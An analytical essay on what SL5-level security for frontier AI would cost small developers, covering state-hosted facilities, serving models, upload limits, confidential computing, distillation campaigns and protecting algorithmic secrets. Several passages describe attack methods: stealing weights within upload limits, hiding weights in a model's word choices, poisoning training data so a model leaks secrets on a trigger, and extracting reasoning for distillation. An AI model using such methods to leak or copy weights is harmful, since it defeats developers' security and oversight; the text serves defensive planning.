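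Some technical choices can reduce the amount of checking that code needs. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports on a meeting about the security of the US government's software supply chain. One participant said that some programming languages and frameworks reduce the risk of whole classes of flaws. Others had succeeded in isolating their builds, and one noted that hermetic builds, which can use only inputs listed in advance, were becoming more common. A developer that already builds its software this way would find it easier to move into a state facility.

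The cost of losing remote work is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people object. If a tenth of the small developer's 200 network users left because they had to be in the office every day, replacing those 20 people at $300,000 each would cost $6 million, or 0.6% of its budget. At the large developer, the same rate would cost about $80 million, or 0.4%. Brundage observes that AI company staff get annoyed at even fairly standard measures, such as having to use a company phone, and worries that severe ones could drive researchers to a competitor. Staff would have less reason to switch if every developer had the same rules, but a tenant in a state facility may be competing with firms that still let staff use work laptops at home.

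Saving money by crowding people into a small secure room would probably be a mistake. The 2017 case study cites an experiment with 166 programmers, in which the fastest finished a task in a tenth of the time the slowest needed. Pay and experience did not explain the difference, but the working environment seemed to, and the top quarter had an average of 78 square feet per person. This doesn't prove that space makes people faster, because better employers may also provide more space. But going from 43 to 78 square feet would cost $17,500 per seat at $500 per square foot. For a researcher who costs $500,000 a year, the extra space would pay for itself within a year if it raised output by 3.5%.

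### Moving to the host's site

The simplest way to avoid building a secure office is to use one at the data centre. The tenant then needs no encrypted long-distance link and can rely on the host's guards and alarms. The ban on live coding beside the weights would still apply, but an engineer could talk in person to the technicians who run the machines.

How much the small developer saves depends on who pays for its rooms there. If the host provides them free, the developer avoids the whole $16.5 million. Replacing each employee who refuses to move would cost $300,000, so 55 refusals among the 200 staff would cancel that saving. If the host charges for the construction costs that rise with the number of seats, the developer saves only the $1.5 million fixed cost and about $1 million a year for guards and managers. Over five years this comes to about $6.75 million, which 23 refusals would cancel.

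More people than that might well refuse. Builders of large data centres look for land and electricity, which are often far from the cities where AI researchers live, as with the campus planned in southern Ohio. A small firm also has fewer jobs elsewhere to offer people who won't go. The firm could instead send only a small team to the site during important runs, but it would still need a secure office in the city, with the same fixed cost.

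If several tenants shared a site, rival researchers would use the same entrance and car park, and probably the same canteen. The host would therefore have to give each tenant its own sealed rooms and network, so some of the fixed construction costs would recur with each tenant, although the tenants could share guards.

### Renting a secure office

Defence contractors can already rent shared SCIFs. The Australian Financial Review's *Welcome to WeWork for spies* (2024) reports that an hour or two near Washington, or in a defence centre such as California or Colorado, cost a few hundred dollars, while full-time users paid a few thousand a month. One provider, Nooks, gives its price as $500 per user per month in RADICL's podcast episode *Nooks' Sean Blackman on Classified Infrastructure as a Service*, though this may not include a permanent desk.

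Renting suits small teams best. If a full-time desk rents for $2,000 a month, each seat costs $24,000 a year. A developer that builds its own room, spreads construction over ten years and pays ordinary office rent of $70 per square foot would spend about $18,000 a year per seat, plus about $1.2 million a year for the site. A team of 50 would pay $1.2 million a year to rent desks or $2.1 million to have its own room. For 1,000 people, renting would cost $24 million a year and having their own room $19.2 million. The two options cost the same at 200 seats, so by this estimate the small developer could choose either.

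Renting also avoids the years of construction and accreditation. Plante Moran says that small contractors otherwise can't win classified work without a SCIF and can't justify the cost of a SCIF without the work. *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44% ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. FAS wants Congress to create a pilot programme for shared commercial facilities. It says that sharing is slow because the government approves facilities for individual customers and contracts, and that Congress had already backed the idea in laws for 2018 and 2022 with little result.

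In September 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced a state-run version called the Secure Space Network. It will place about 50 mobile SCIFs at military bases, business advice centres and other sites, so that suppliers without secure rooms can do classified work. The network is the closest existing programme to a state service that would give small AI developers secure offices, although it was not designed for them.

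Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that a company using the network would still need a facility clearance, the government's approval of the firm itself. A tenant working only in the state's rooms could use a version that doesn't allow it to store classified material on its own premises. But the government or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the firm, and officials check for foreign ownership and influence. Burkhart and colleagues also note that nobody has said whether companies will have to pay.

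The clearance can take a long time too. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that DCSA, which also handles these cases, processes roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year, returns 67% of them as incomplete and gives no timeline. A state host could sponsor its tenants and help them with the forms, which would be most useful to firms that are new to the agency.

The mobile rooms may also be too small for a research team. The Department of War did not give their size in its announcement, but a 40-foot shipping container has about 320 square feet of floor space, enough for two people at 150 square feet each or seven at 43. Units of that size could be used for occasional work on a training run, but 50 of them would not replace a research office.

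Existing shared SCIFs also require visitors to hold a government clearance, so most foreign researchers could not use them. They have no connection to the host's network, and a developer would probably not want a rival's engineers at the next desk. A state host could instead open secure office buildings in the few cities where most researchers live, with a separate sealed suite for each tenant. The tenants would share the guards, the alarm response and perhaps the encrypted link. With five tenants in a building, each would pay about $210,000 a year for guards and managers instead of about $1 million, if the building needed no more staff than it would for a single tenant. If they also shared the link, a failed encryptor could cut off all five companies from their training runs at once.

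## Serving the trained model to customers

A developer earns nothing from a trained model until customers can use it. Most customers expect to reach it over the internet, but the SL5 network has no outside connection, and Thiergart and colleagues allow no public-facing systems on it. To sell the model to the public, the developer would have to copy the weights to machines outside that network.

A developer may want the machines that serve its model to be in several places, partly for speed. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while a model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 20 seconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Customers would hardly notice the distance in a written exchange, but they would notice it in a spoken conversation or when a program calls the model hundreds of times in a row.

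Capacity matters more because running models and ongoing research now appear to take a growing share of spending on AI computing, which training used to dominate, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A state host may also have promised its chips to the next tenant. Some customers have to keep their data in their own country. A developer that serves customers from a single site also loses all its sales whenever that site fails.

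The number of copies of the weights depends on how much the developer sells. A million output tokens from Anthropic's Fable model cost $50, according to a Fortune figure cited in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). At that price, and ignoring what customers pay for input tokens, the small developer from the earlier example would have to sell about 55 billion tokens a day to cover its $1 billion budget, and the large one about 1.1 trillion to cover $20 billion. If a server with eight chips holds one full copy of the weights and generates 5,000 tokens a second across all users, the small developer needs about 130 copies on an average day and the large one about 2,500.

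A thief needs only one copy of a trained model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in other companies' data centres, contrasts serving a model with training it, when the weights keep changing and stay on closely controlled machines. A finished model stays unchanged in the memory of rented chips, where other customers' programs, neighbouring chips on the same network or someone tapping the wiring might read it. Buying chips from several manufacturers, as OpenAI agreed to do in 2025, adds to the problem because each design has different security features, as elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

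Guarding these sites has weaker economies of scale than guarding a training facility, because a developer with more customers usually has more sites. If each site costs $100 million a year to secure, a small developer with one site spends 10% of its budget and a large one with ten sites spends 5%. The small developer's share is twice the large one's, but it would be 20 times as large if each had only one site to secure. If the small developer needed three sites in all because it had customers abroad, its share would rise to 30%.

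### Limiting how much data can leave

Model weights take up far more space than the answers a model writes. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) suggests using this difference to slow theft. If servers can send out only a fixed amount of data each day, even an attacker who fully controls them can't copy the weights quickly. Anthropic has adopted such limits, according to Rinberg, whose co-authors include an Anthropic employee.

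The draft SL5 standard puts the limit in hardware at the edge of each weight enclave, so it holds even if nobody notices the attack. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the figure according to the size of its model and the length of time it wants a theft to take. They have internal use in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to a service for customers. The shortest time in which a thief could take the whole model is

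T = M / L

where M is the size of the model and L is the amount of data allowed out each day. The developer can't set L below the traffic its customers pay for.

The table assumes a model of 1 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, or 1 terabyte (TB), 4 bytes of text per token, and a limit equal to the average traffic. The last column shows what happens if the developer compresses its answers to a tenth of their size before sending them and lowers the limit to match.

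| Output tokens per day | Data out per day | Time to take the model | With compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 250 days | 2,500 days |
| 55 billion | 220 GB | 4.5 days | 45 days |
| 1 trillion | 4 TB | 6 hours | 2.5 days |
| 1 trillion, spread over 100 enclaves | 40 GB from each | 25 days from each | 250 days from each |

With the same model, a developer with a thousandth of the traffic has a thousand times as long to notice and stop a theft. Most safeguards burden small developers more, but this one works better for them because they have few customers. However, a billion tokens a day at $50 per million brings in only about $18 million a year. By the time a small developer sells enough to cover its budget, it has 4.5 days to notice and stop a theft, down from 250.

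The small developer also benefits only if its model is large. If the model had only 100 billion parameters, a thief could steal it in about 11 hours at the same volume of sales.

For the largest services, the limit alone gives little protection. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a thief would need roughly one day to steal the weights. A reader used other public figures to estimate 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and weights of 1 to 10 TB. With those ranges, the theft could take anywhere from a couple of hours to ten days.

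Spreading the load over 100 enclaves slows a thief who has broken into only one, but it leaves 100 copies of the model to guard. A thief who controlled all 100 could take a different hundredth of the model from each and finish in six hours. If every enclave runs identical software, one flaw could give a thief access to all of them.

Real limits also need room for busy periods. If the small developer sets its limit at three times average traffic, a thief could use the spare capacity to steal the model in a little over two days without slowing any customer's service. But monitoring would show the traffic tripling, so a careful thief would use less. At 1% of average traffic, stealing the model would take about 15 months at the small developer and 23 days at the large one.

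A thief might hide stolen model weights inside ordinary answers, for example by making a compromised server choose between equally plausible words according to a code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check that estimates the likelihood that the stated model produced each token without tampering. The results put an upper bound on how much data an attacker could hide. The check doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights through its intended behaviour. It also uses computing power, so it costs the developer more as the amount of traffic checked grows.

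### Sending less

Compression makes a stricter limit practical because text compresses much better than weights do. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict each next word and stored only the information needed to correct its predictions. Earlier work had shown that this method shrinks text such as Wikipedia to about a tenth of its size, compared with a third for gzip, a common compression program. The basic method shrank real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size, and small add-ons trained on particular subjects reduced that to about 9%.

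They also tested a more extreme method, in which a weak model outside the protected area attempts a problem and then asks a strong model inside it ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. The weak model closed between 23% and 72% of the gap to the strong one on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. But on the easier tests, the weak model did almost as well when it answered its own questions. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production, and customers who pay for the strong model are unlikely to accept it as it stands.

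Thiergart and colleagues suggest simpler ways to reduce how much output leaves the enclave. The enclave could discard the model's "thinking" tokens, the reasoning it writes before its answer, or send out a summary instead of the full results. A strong model inside the enclave could also write a high-level plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

Limiting outgoing data depends on the model being much larger than its useful output, and Thiergart and colleagues say that other developers need different controls. A 1 MB image takes up as much space as 250,000 tokens, and a service that sends out a million such images a day releases 1 TB. The limit would therefore give little protection to a small developer that makes images or video.

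Customised models are also hard to protect by limiting outgoing data. Developers often store a customer's fine-tuning as a small add-on to the main model, typically 10 to 200 MB. Rinberg gives the example of a research team that sends out about 0.7 GB of answers a day. If outgoing data were limited to that rate, an attacker could still copy out an add-on in between 20 minutes and seven hours, depending on its size.

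### RAND's secure inference centre

RAND's 2026 design for secure inference centres uses separate partitions, so a thief who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. It also uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A customer's question might enter through one diode and the answer leave through another.

RAND would also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a component behaves as its designers specified. The proofs would cover the rules by which the separate parts exchange messages. Designers would work from the overall concept down to the individual circuits and give each component only the functions it needs. Limiting the functions keeps the proofs manageable and leaves attackers fewer possible ways in.

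Some of the limits that RAND concedes would affect a commercial service more than others. Restricted connectivity is tolerable if customers exchange only text with the model, since a program on the customer's side can search the web or run code and send back the results. Fixed software is a bigger problem because developers regularly change how they serve a model to make it cheaper or add features, and each change to a verified component would need new proofs. A competitor on ordinary servers could release the same improvement in days.

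The cost of designing and verifying such a centre is mostly fixed, and a second centre could reuse the plans. So a government could pay for the design once and let small developers use it. But RAND doesn't recommend such centres for general commercial use, so a developer that sells mainly to businesses would still need to serve its customers from somewhere else.

### Confidential computing

Some developers will have to run their models on someone else's machines. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights there by keeping them encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The processor sends the developer a signed description of the software it is running, and the developer releases the decryption key only if the description matches a version it has approved. Irregular, an AI security company, says that no one outside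 the protected area can then see the weights or the data, even though both are unencrypted inside it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish protecting the customer's data from protecting the developer's model. A state-run service would need to do both, since customers may not want government technicians to read their questions, and developers may not want those technicians to copy the weights.

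For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank areas of AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth, but neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers. In an industry survey reported by VentureBeat, 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing, but only 18% had it in production.

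Encryption takes some computing time, especially when data moves in and out of the AI chip, and the loss varies with the model and the hardware. If it were 5%, a small developer that spends $200 million a year on serving would lose $10 million, or 1% of its total budget. A large developer that spends $4 billion would lose $200 million, also 1%. This cost has no economies of scale, though both developers would also need specialists to set up the system and check the signed descriptions.

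The main weakness is that manufacturers don't design their chips to withstand physical attack. A foreign intelligence service might bribe a technician who has hours alone with a server. *CloakLM* notes that encrypting data in transit doesn't stop an attacker from reconstructing a model from weights already in the chip's memory. The paper proposes breaking up and rearranging the weights in memory to make a raw copy harder to reassemble. Nvidia's new Rubin systems extend encryption across a whole rack, which should help against someone tapping the cables between chips.

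The draft SL5 standard requires protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted, and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects an attack. Until manufacturers sell such chips, confidential computing is useful mainly against remote attackers and dishonest administrators, and serving sites still need guards.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also learn from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can pose as a customer and collect answers for the same purpose. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because the developer sells those answers.

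Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies bought it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

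OpenAI made a similar complaint in a February letter to a US House committee. It wrote that Chinese companies were getting around its restrictions through "third-party routers", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Anthropic later attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Exame reports another 12 million exchanges over 14 days in July that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The campaign attributed to Alibaba used about 3,500 accounts and averaged roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the campaigns disclosed in February. The accounts shared one fixed prompt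 designed to extract Claude's reasoning, which helped Anthropic connect them.

These accusations come from one company, Anthropic, which also uses them to argue for export controls on AI chips. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI supports the general charge, although it may rest partly on what the companies reported. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share their findings with each other and with cloud providers.

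A small developer might find a large campaign easier to spot than a large developer would. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day would be 3 billion tokens, which is more than 5% of the small developer's daily output but only about 0.3% of the large one's. A smaller campaign would be harder for either to spot. All the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February would total about 150 million tokens, which even the small developer produces in four minutes. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. This traffic would look like ordinary use because real customers wrote the questions.

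Anthropic says it invests heavily in detection but gives no figure. Its defences include classifiers that detect suspicious patterns, tools that link coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploit. Much of this cost is fixed. A team of 15 people at $400,000 each costs $6 million a year, which is 0.6% of the small developer's budget and 0.03% of the large one's. The large developer would probably want a bigger team, but not the 300 people that 0.6% of its budget would pay for.

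False alarms add to the work. If a developer has 100,000 customer accounts, including 200 fraudulent ones run by distillers, a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 180 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers. Reviewing all of these accounts by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 590 hours. If the developer instead gave every flagged account worse answers without review, more than five honest customers would be affected for each distiller.

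Discarding the thinking tokens would also help a little against distillation, since distillers want to see how a model reasons. But according to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces similar material.

State hosting of the training run does not address these problems. A shared detection service could help, because a reseller may spread its traffic over several developers and clouds, while a small developer sees only its own accounts. The service would reduce R, the fixed cost that stays with each developer, but developers would have to share information about their customers.

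### Serving only inside the facility

The safest option is never to let the weights leave the data centre where the model was trained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping them there and perhaps in a few other data centres, but for a different purpose. Inspectors who want to monitor every use of a model have to know where every copy is.

The developer would then have few customers. Government staff could use the model in secure rooms connected to the SL5 network, and the developer could use it for its own research and sell the results. That might suit a developer whose model is about to automate AI research, the case that most concerns Thiergart and colleagues. A small developer with investors to satisfy would find this much harder. If the state were both its host and its main customer, the developer would have little bargaining power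 with the state in either role.

As a compromise, the developer could keep the strongest model inside and sell a smaller one, distilled from it, on ordinary servers. The draft allows this as long as the smaller model isn't capable enough to need SL5 protection. A thief who broke into those servers would get only the smaller model. But if the small developer could charge only $10 per million tokens instead of $50 and sold the same number, its revenue would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. A large developer that serves its best model to everyone would take many of the customers who wanted a more capable model.

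### A state-run service

A state could instead run a separate serving centre, outside the SL5 network, that exchanges text with the internet under a strict limit. The small developer's 130 servers, or about 400 for busy periods, would fill only part of a large data centre, so the state could house several small developers but might not have room for a large one.

The host would have to give each tenant its own limit. Five tenants of this size together produce about 1.1 TB of text a day. If they shared one allowance, a thief inside one tenant's servers could use all of it and take a model in 22 hours instead of 4.5 days.

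The tenant would keep most of its revenue but might earn it later. If official approval delays a new model by 30 days, and the model would have raised yearly sales of $1 billion by 20%, the tenant would lose about $16 million. A large developer with the same approval process would lose the same share of its sales. A new firm waiting to launch its first model would lose all its sales for those 30 days, or about $82 million if it would have sold $1 billion a year.

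Serving customers from state-hosted machines reduces a developer's independence more than training on them does. The state could switch off the developer's only source of income, reserve the chips for itself in an emergency, or press the developer to block answers that officials disliked. Foreign customers may also hesitate to send confidential documents to a data center run by the US government. Confidential computing would let them check that the host's software cannot read their data, but they would still have to trust the state not to attack its own machines physically. A contract that guarantees capacity and lets the developer move elsewhere would help, provided a commercial alternative with adequate security exists.

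### Using a large cloud provider

Serving the model through a cloud provider does the least harm to revenue, because the provider already has data centres in many countries, spare capacity and a sales force. If the provider kept 20% of sales, the small developer would pay $200 million on sales of $1 billion. That is twice the assumed cost of securing one serving site, but the fee would also cover marketing, billing and access to the provider's data centres.

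If a developer serves its model through a cloud provider, the weights would be only as well protected as they are at the provider's least secure site, and the provider's staff and contractors would become part of the risk. The developer could restrict the model to a few sites and insist on confidential computing, but if it is a small customer, it may lack the influence to get special terms. Selling through several clouds also makes distillation harder to spot, because each provider sees only part of the traffic.

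Some providers also compete with the developers they host. Google, for example, sells its own models through its cloud, so a small developer using that cloud depends on a rival for chips and access to customers, and the rival sets the prices. The developer could reduce this dependence by using two providers, but it would then have to check two sets of security features and guard more copies of its weights.

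## Algorithmic secrets held by people and documents

Nobody can list every place a training technique is held, because everyone who understands it knows it from memory, whereas a developer can list where copies of its model's weights are stored even when it serves the model from several clouds.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into usable chatbots, is an example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training steers the first model towards answers the second one scores highly. Explaining this takes less than a minute. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a spy who had learned the core techniques before publication could have made every language model trained afterwards more useful.

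Some insights are too bulky to memorise. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would have to copy. But an insight's value isn't strongly related to how easy it is to defend, so a developer can't count on its best ideas being the hardest to steal.

### RAND's workshop on insights

For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten completed worksheets separately. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants judged which attacks were feasible for each of five classes of attacker, and which attacks a defender could mitigate. RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from one to five, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

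A high score therefore seems to mean that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would probably succeed. The panel had four security engineers and four security leaders but only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety, so it was better qualified to judge whether an attack would work than how much a defence would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject, so outsiders can't check how divided the experts were.

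The study lists 44 attack routes, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six are specific to insights:

- former employees, who may not realise that what they know is secret;
- elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards the secret;
- surveillance from outside, for example through an office window;
- surveillance from inside, for example with a microphone hidden in a meeting room;
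- shoulder surfing, which means reading someone's screen in person;
- poisoned training data that makes a model copy out secrets when it meets a particular trigger.

All but the last of these depend on someone seeing, hearing or remembering something. They can also take little effort. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers who tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

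The participants worried most about human intelligence work, such as bribery, elicitation and planting job candidates. They were also concerned about employees who accidentally reveal secrets at a conference or a party, with no spy involved. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some of the 44 routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A small developer would have to deal with these before it gained much from a state's more expensive protection.

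### The five insight levels

RAND's Insight Security Levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are based on the same five classes of attacker as its Security Levels (SLs) for weights. Each ISL assumes that the developer already has the corresponding protection for weights and adds measures for insights. A developer can choose different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

The main method is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people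 can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.

| Level | Some of what the level adds | What Chen receives | What a thief with Chen's access gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects attacks on computers and networks | The full recipe, from the training team's files | Secrets from every team |
| ISL2 | Access by role, exit procedures for leavers, sharing by need to know | A summary, which her manager requests from the training team's lead | Her own team's files and the summary |
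| ISL3 | Named compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices or USB sticks | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel | The same, but repeated requests to other compartments raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, travel approval, searches at the exit | The summary, after two people approve it, with a mark unique to her copy | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy to her |
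| ISL5 | Separate SCIF-standard facilities, cleared staff, no remote work | The summary on a storage device, from people whose names she doesn't know | The same, with no network path to the training team |

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Staff start to notice restrictions at ISL3, where the developer also screens new employees and looks for unusual behaviour on its systems. At ISL4, staff can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers, must report personal relationships that might expose them to pressure, and must take holidays so that someone else sees their work. ISL5 may require them to live at or near the site.

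Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some measures at the top two levels could take years to prepare. At ISL4, a state host could help most by providing shielded rooms and checking hardware for tampering, which it would do for the data centre anyway. The case for government help is clearest at ISL5, where access requires a national clearance or an equivalent check. Like any clearance, this creates difficulties for foreign staff.

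The experts largely agreed on the lower levels. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential against a state. The experts also disagreed about measures that slow research. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

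### A team of 30

Having few employees is an advantage at first, because fewer people know the secrets. Suppose a small developer has 30 core researchers and a large one has 1,000, and each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given technique each year. If everyone knows the technique, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 26% at the small developer and nearly 100% at the large one. If the large developer told only 50 people, its risk would fall to about 40%, which is still higher than the small developer's.

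But any one of the 30 people could reveal everything. RAND's benchmark for ISL4 is meant to prevent a single insider from reaching a complete set of insights, so the small developer has to divide its team into compartments. ISL5 also bars people in the most sensitive compartments from working in any others that aren't closely related.

Suppose the small developer creates five compartments of six people, for model architecture, data, the training recipe, post-training and serving. If each compartment asks every other one a question a week, there are 20 questions. In RAND's ISL5 scenario, two researchers prepare each answer and a security officer reviews it. If each researcher spends four hours on an answer and the officer spends one, the answers take 160 researcher hours and 20 officer hours a week. The researcher hours equal the working time of four people, or 13% of the team. In a research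 staff of 1,000 with the same compartments and questions, those four people would be 0.4%. A larger staff would ask more questions, but one answer could serve many people.

The host could provide the security officer, which would save 20 of the 180 hours, but it couldn't prepare the answers, because only someone who understands a technique can decide how much of it to reveal.

Staffing would be harder still. With one researcher on compulsory leave and another ill, a compartment has four people left, two of whom may be preparing an answer. It can't borrow anyone from another compartment. Someone also has to decide how the architecture, data and recipe fit together in one training run. In a small firm that person is often a founder who also writes code, and the rule against working across compartments would exclude them from most of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that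 the rule is particularly hard to apply to AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

DeepSeek shows that a core team of this size is realistic. A Hoover Institution study identifies a "Key Team" of 31 people in the author lists of DeepSeek's papers. Nearly all of them worked in research and engineering, and one, Yanhong Xu, also had a role in data annotation. Holding both roles would break the ISL5 rule if DeepSeek put them in separate top compartments. Author lists don't show who knew which secrets, but they suggest how much a small team relies on broad roles.

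A small developer could compromise by dividing its team of 30 into two compartments of 15 closely connected people. An insider could then take about half the secrets, and the firm would need far fewer formal answers. Without changing how it works, the team can probably reach ISL3 at most, because that level requires compartments but lets one person belong to several.

### When researchers change jobs

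Compartments limit what researchers can learn, but researchers who resign still know what they learned. People move between AI companies all the time and take secrets with them, as Brundage notes. In many places, an employer can delay this with a non-compete agreement, which bars a departing employee from joining a competitor for a set period. California, where many leading AI developers are based, has a strong public policy against such agreements.

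According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), California also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. Under this doctrine, a court can step in when someone's new job is so similar to their old one that they are bound to use their former employer's secrets. A California court reasoned in 2002 that adopting it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. A developer that sues in California has to show that its competitor actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

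Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It accused two of them of taking source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. By June, the case rested on an allegation that while OpenAI was recruiting Xuechen Li, one of the xAI engineers, he gave its engineers a presentation revealing how xAI trained its Grok 4 model.

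Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains a second reason, which matters more for other developers. Even if Li had revealed secrets, merely hearing them didn't count as acquiring them under the federal trade secrets law, though a candidate who volunteers such secrets may still be liable. The ruling tested xAI's legal claim before any trial, so it did not establish what Li said. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that xAI has given notice that it will appeal and that OpenAI seeks more than $1 million in legal costs.

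Stolen files give a court more evidence than memorized secrets, because a researcher who leaves with only what they remember creates no record of taking it. Apple sued OpenAI in July, alleging that a former engineer had kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving. *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* (Berg, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation in October. These are allegations, but they show why ISL3's document labels and logs are useful even when they fail to prevent a theft, since a developer can use them as evidence.

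If 15% of researchers leave each year, a small developer with 30 researchers loses four or five, each of whom may know most of its secrets. A large developer with 1,000 researchers loses 150, most of whom know only a part. The large developer therefore leaks more often, but a single departure can expose a much larger share of the small developer's secrets. A lawsuit that costs $1 million takes up 0.1% of the small developer's $1 billion budget, compared with 0.005% of the large developer's $20 billion budget. The small developer is also less able to match a high offer from a rival.

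Techniques spread faster through publication than through employees changing jobs. ISL4 requires the developer to review papers, blog posts and other public statements that might reveal a technique. But small developers also learn from others' papers, so they lose a source of ideas if the whole industry becomes more secretive.

### How long a secret lasts

A secret also loses its value when a rival works it out independently. The best-known recent case is OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which used a similar approach. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes R1's reasoning as roughly comparable to o1's and gives DeepSeek's staff as a reported 100 to 150 engineers. DeepSeek later said that R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' outputs,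 according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

If that account is right, rediscovery took about four months from o1's release. OpenAI's researchers must have known the technique before the release, so the secret lasted longer than that. Rivals also learned from the release that the idea worked, which may be one of the most useful things to know about it. This is only one case, and failed attempts to reproduce a technique attract much less attention. DeepSeek's staff was small, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A rival with fewer chips might have taken longer.

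*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT, estimates how much private techniques contribute to model performance. It compares 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and statistically separates the effects of computing power, advances shared across the industry, and advantages specific to one company. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions*, computing power alone explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, while private and shared techniques matter considerably more for less advanced models.

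Algorithmic secrets matter most for making smaller models efficient. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score on a standard test fell by a factor of 50 over the period studied. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000, and private and shared techniques contributed about equally. The method cannot draw on companies' internal information, so some of the gain it attributes to private techniques may come from better data.

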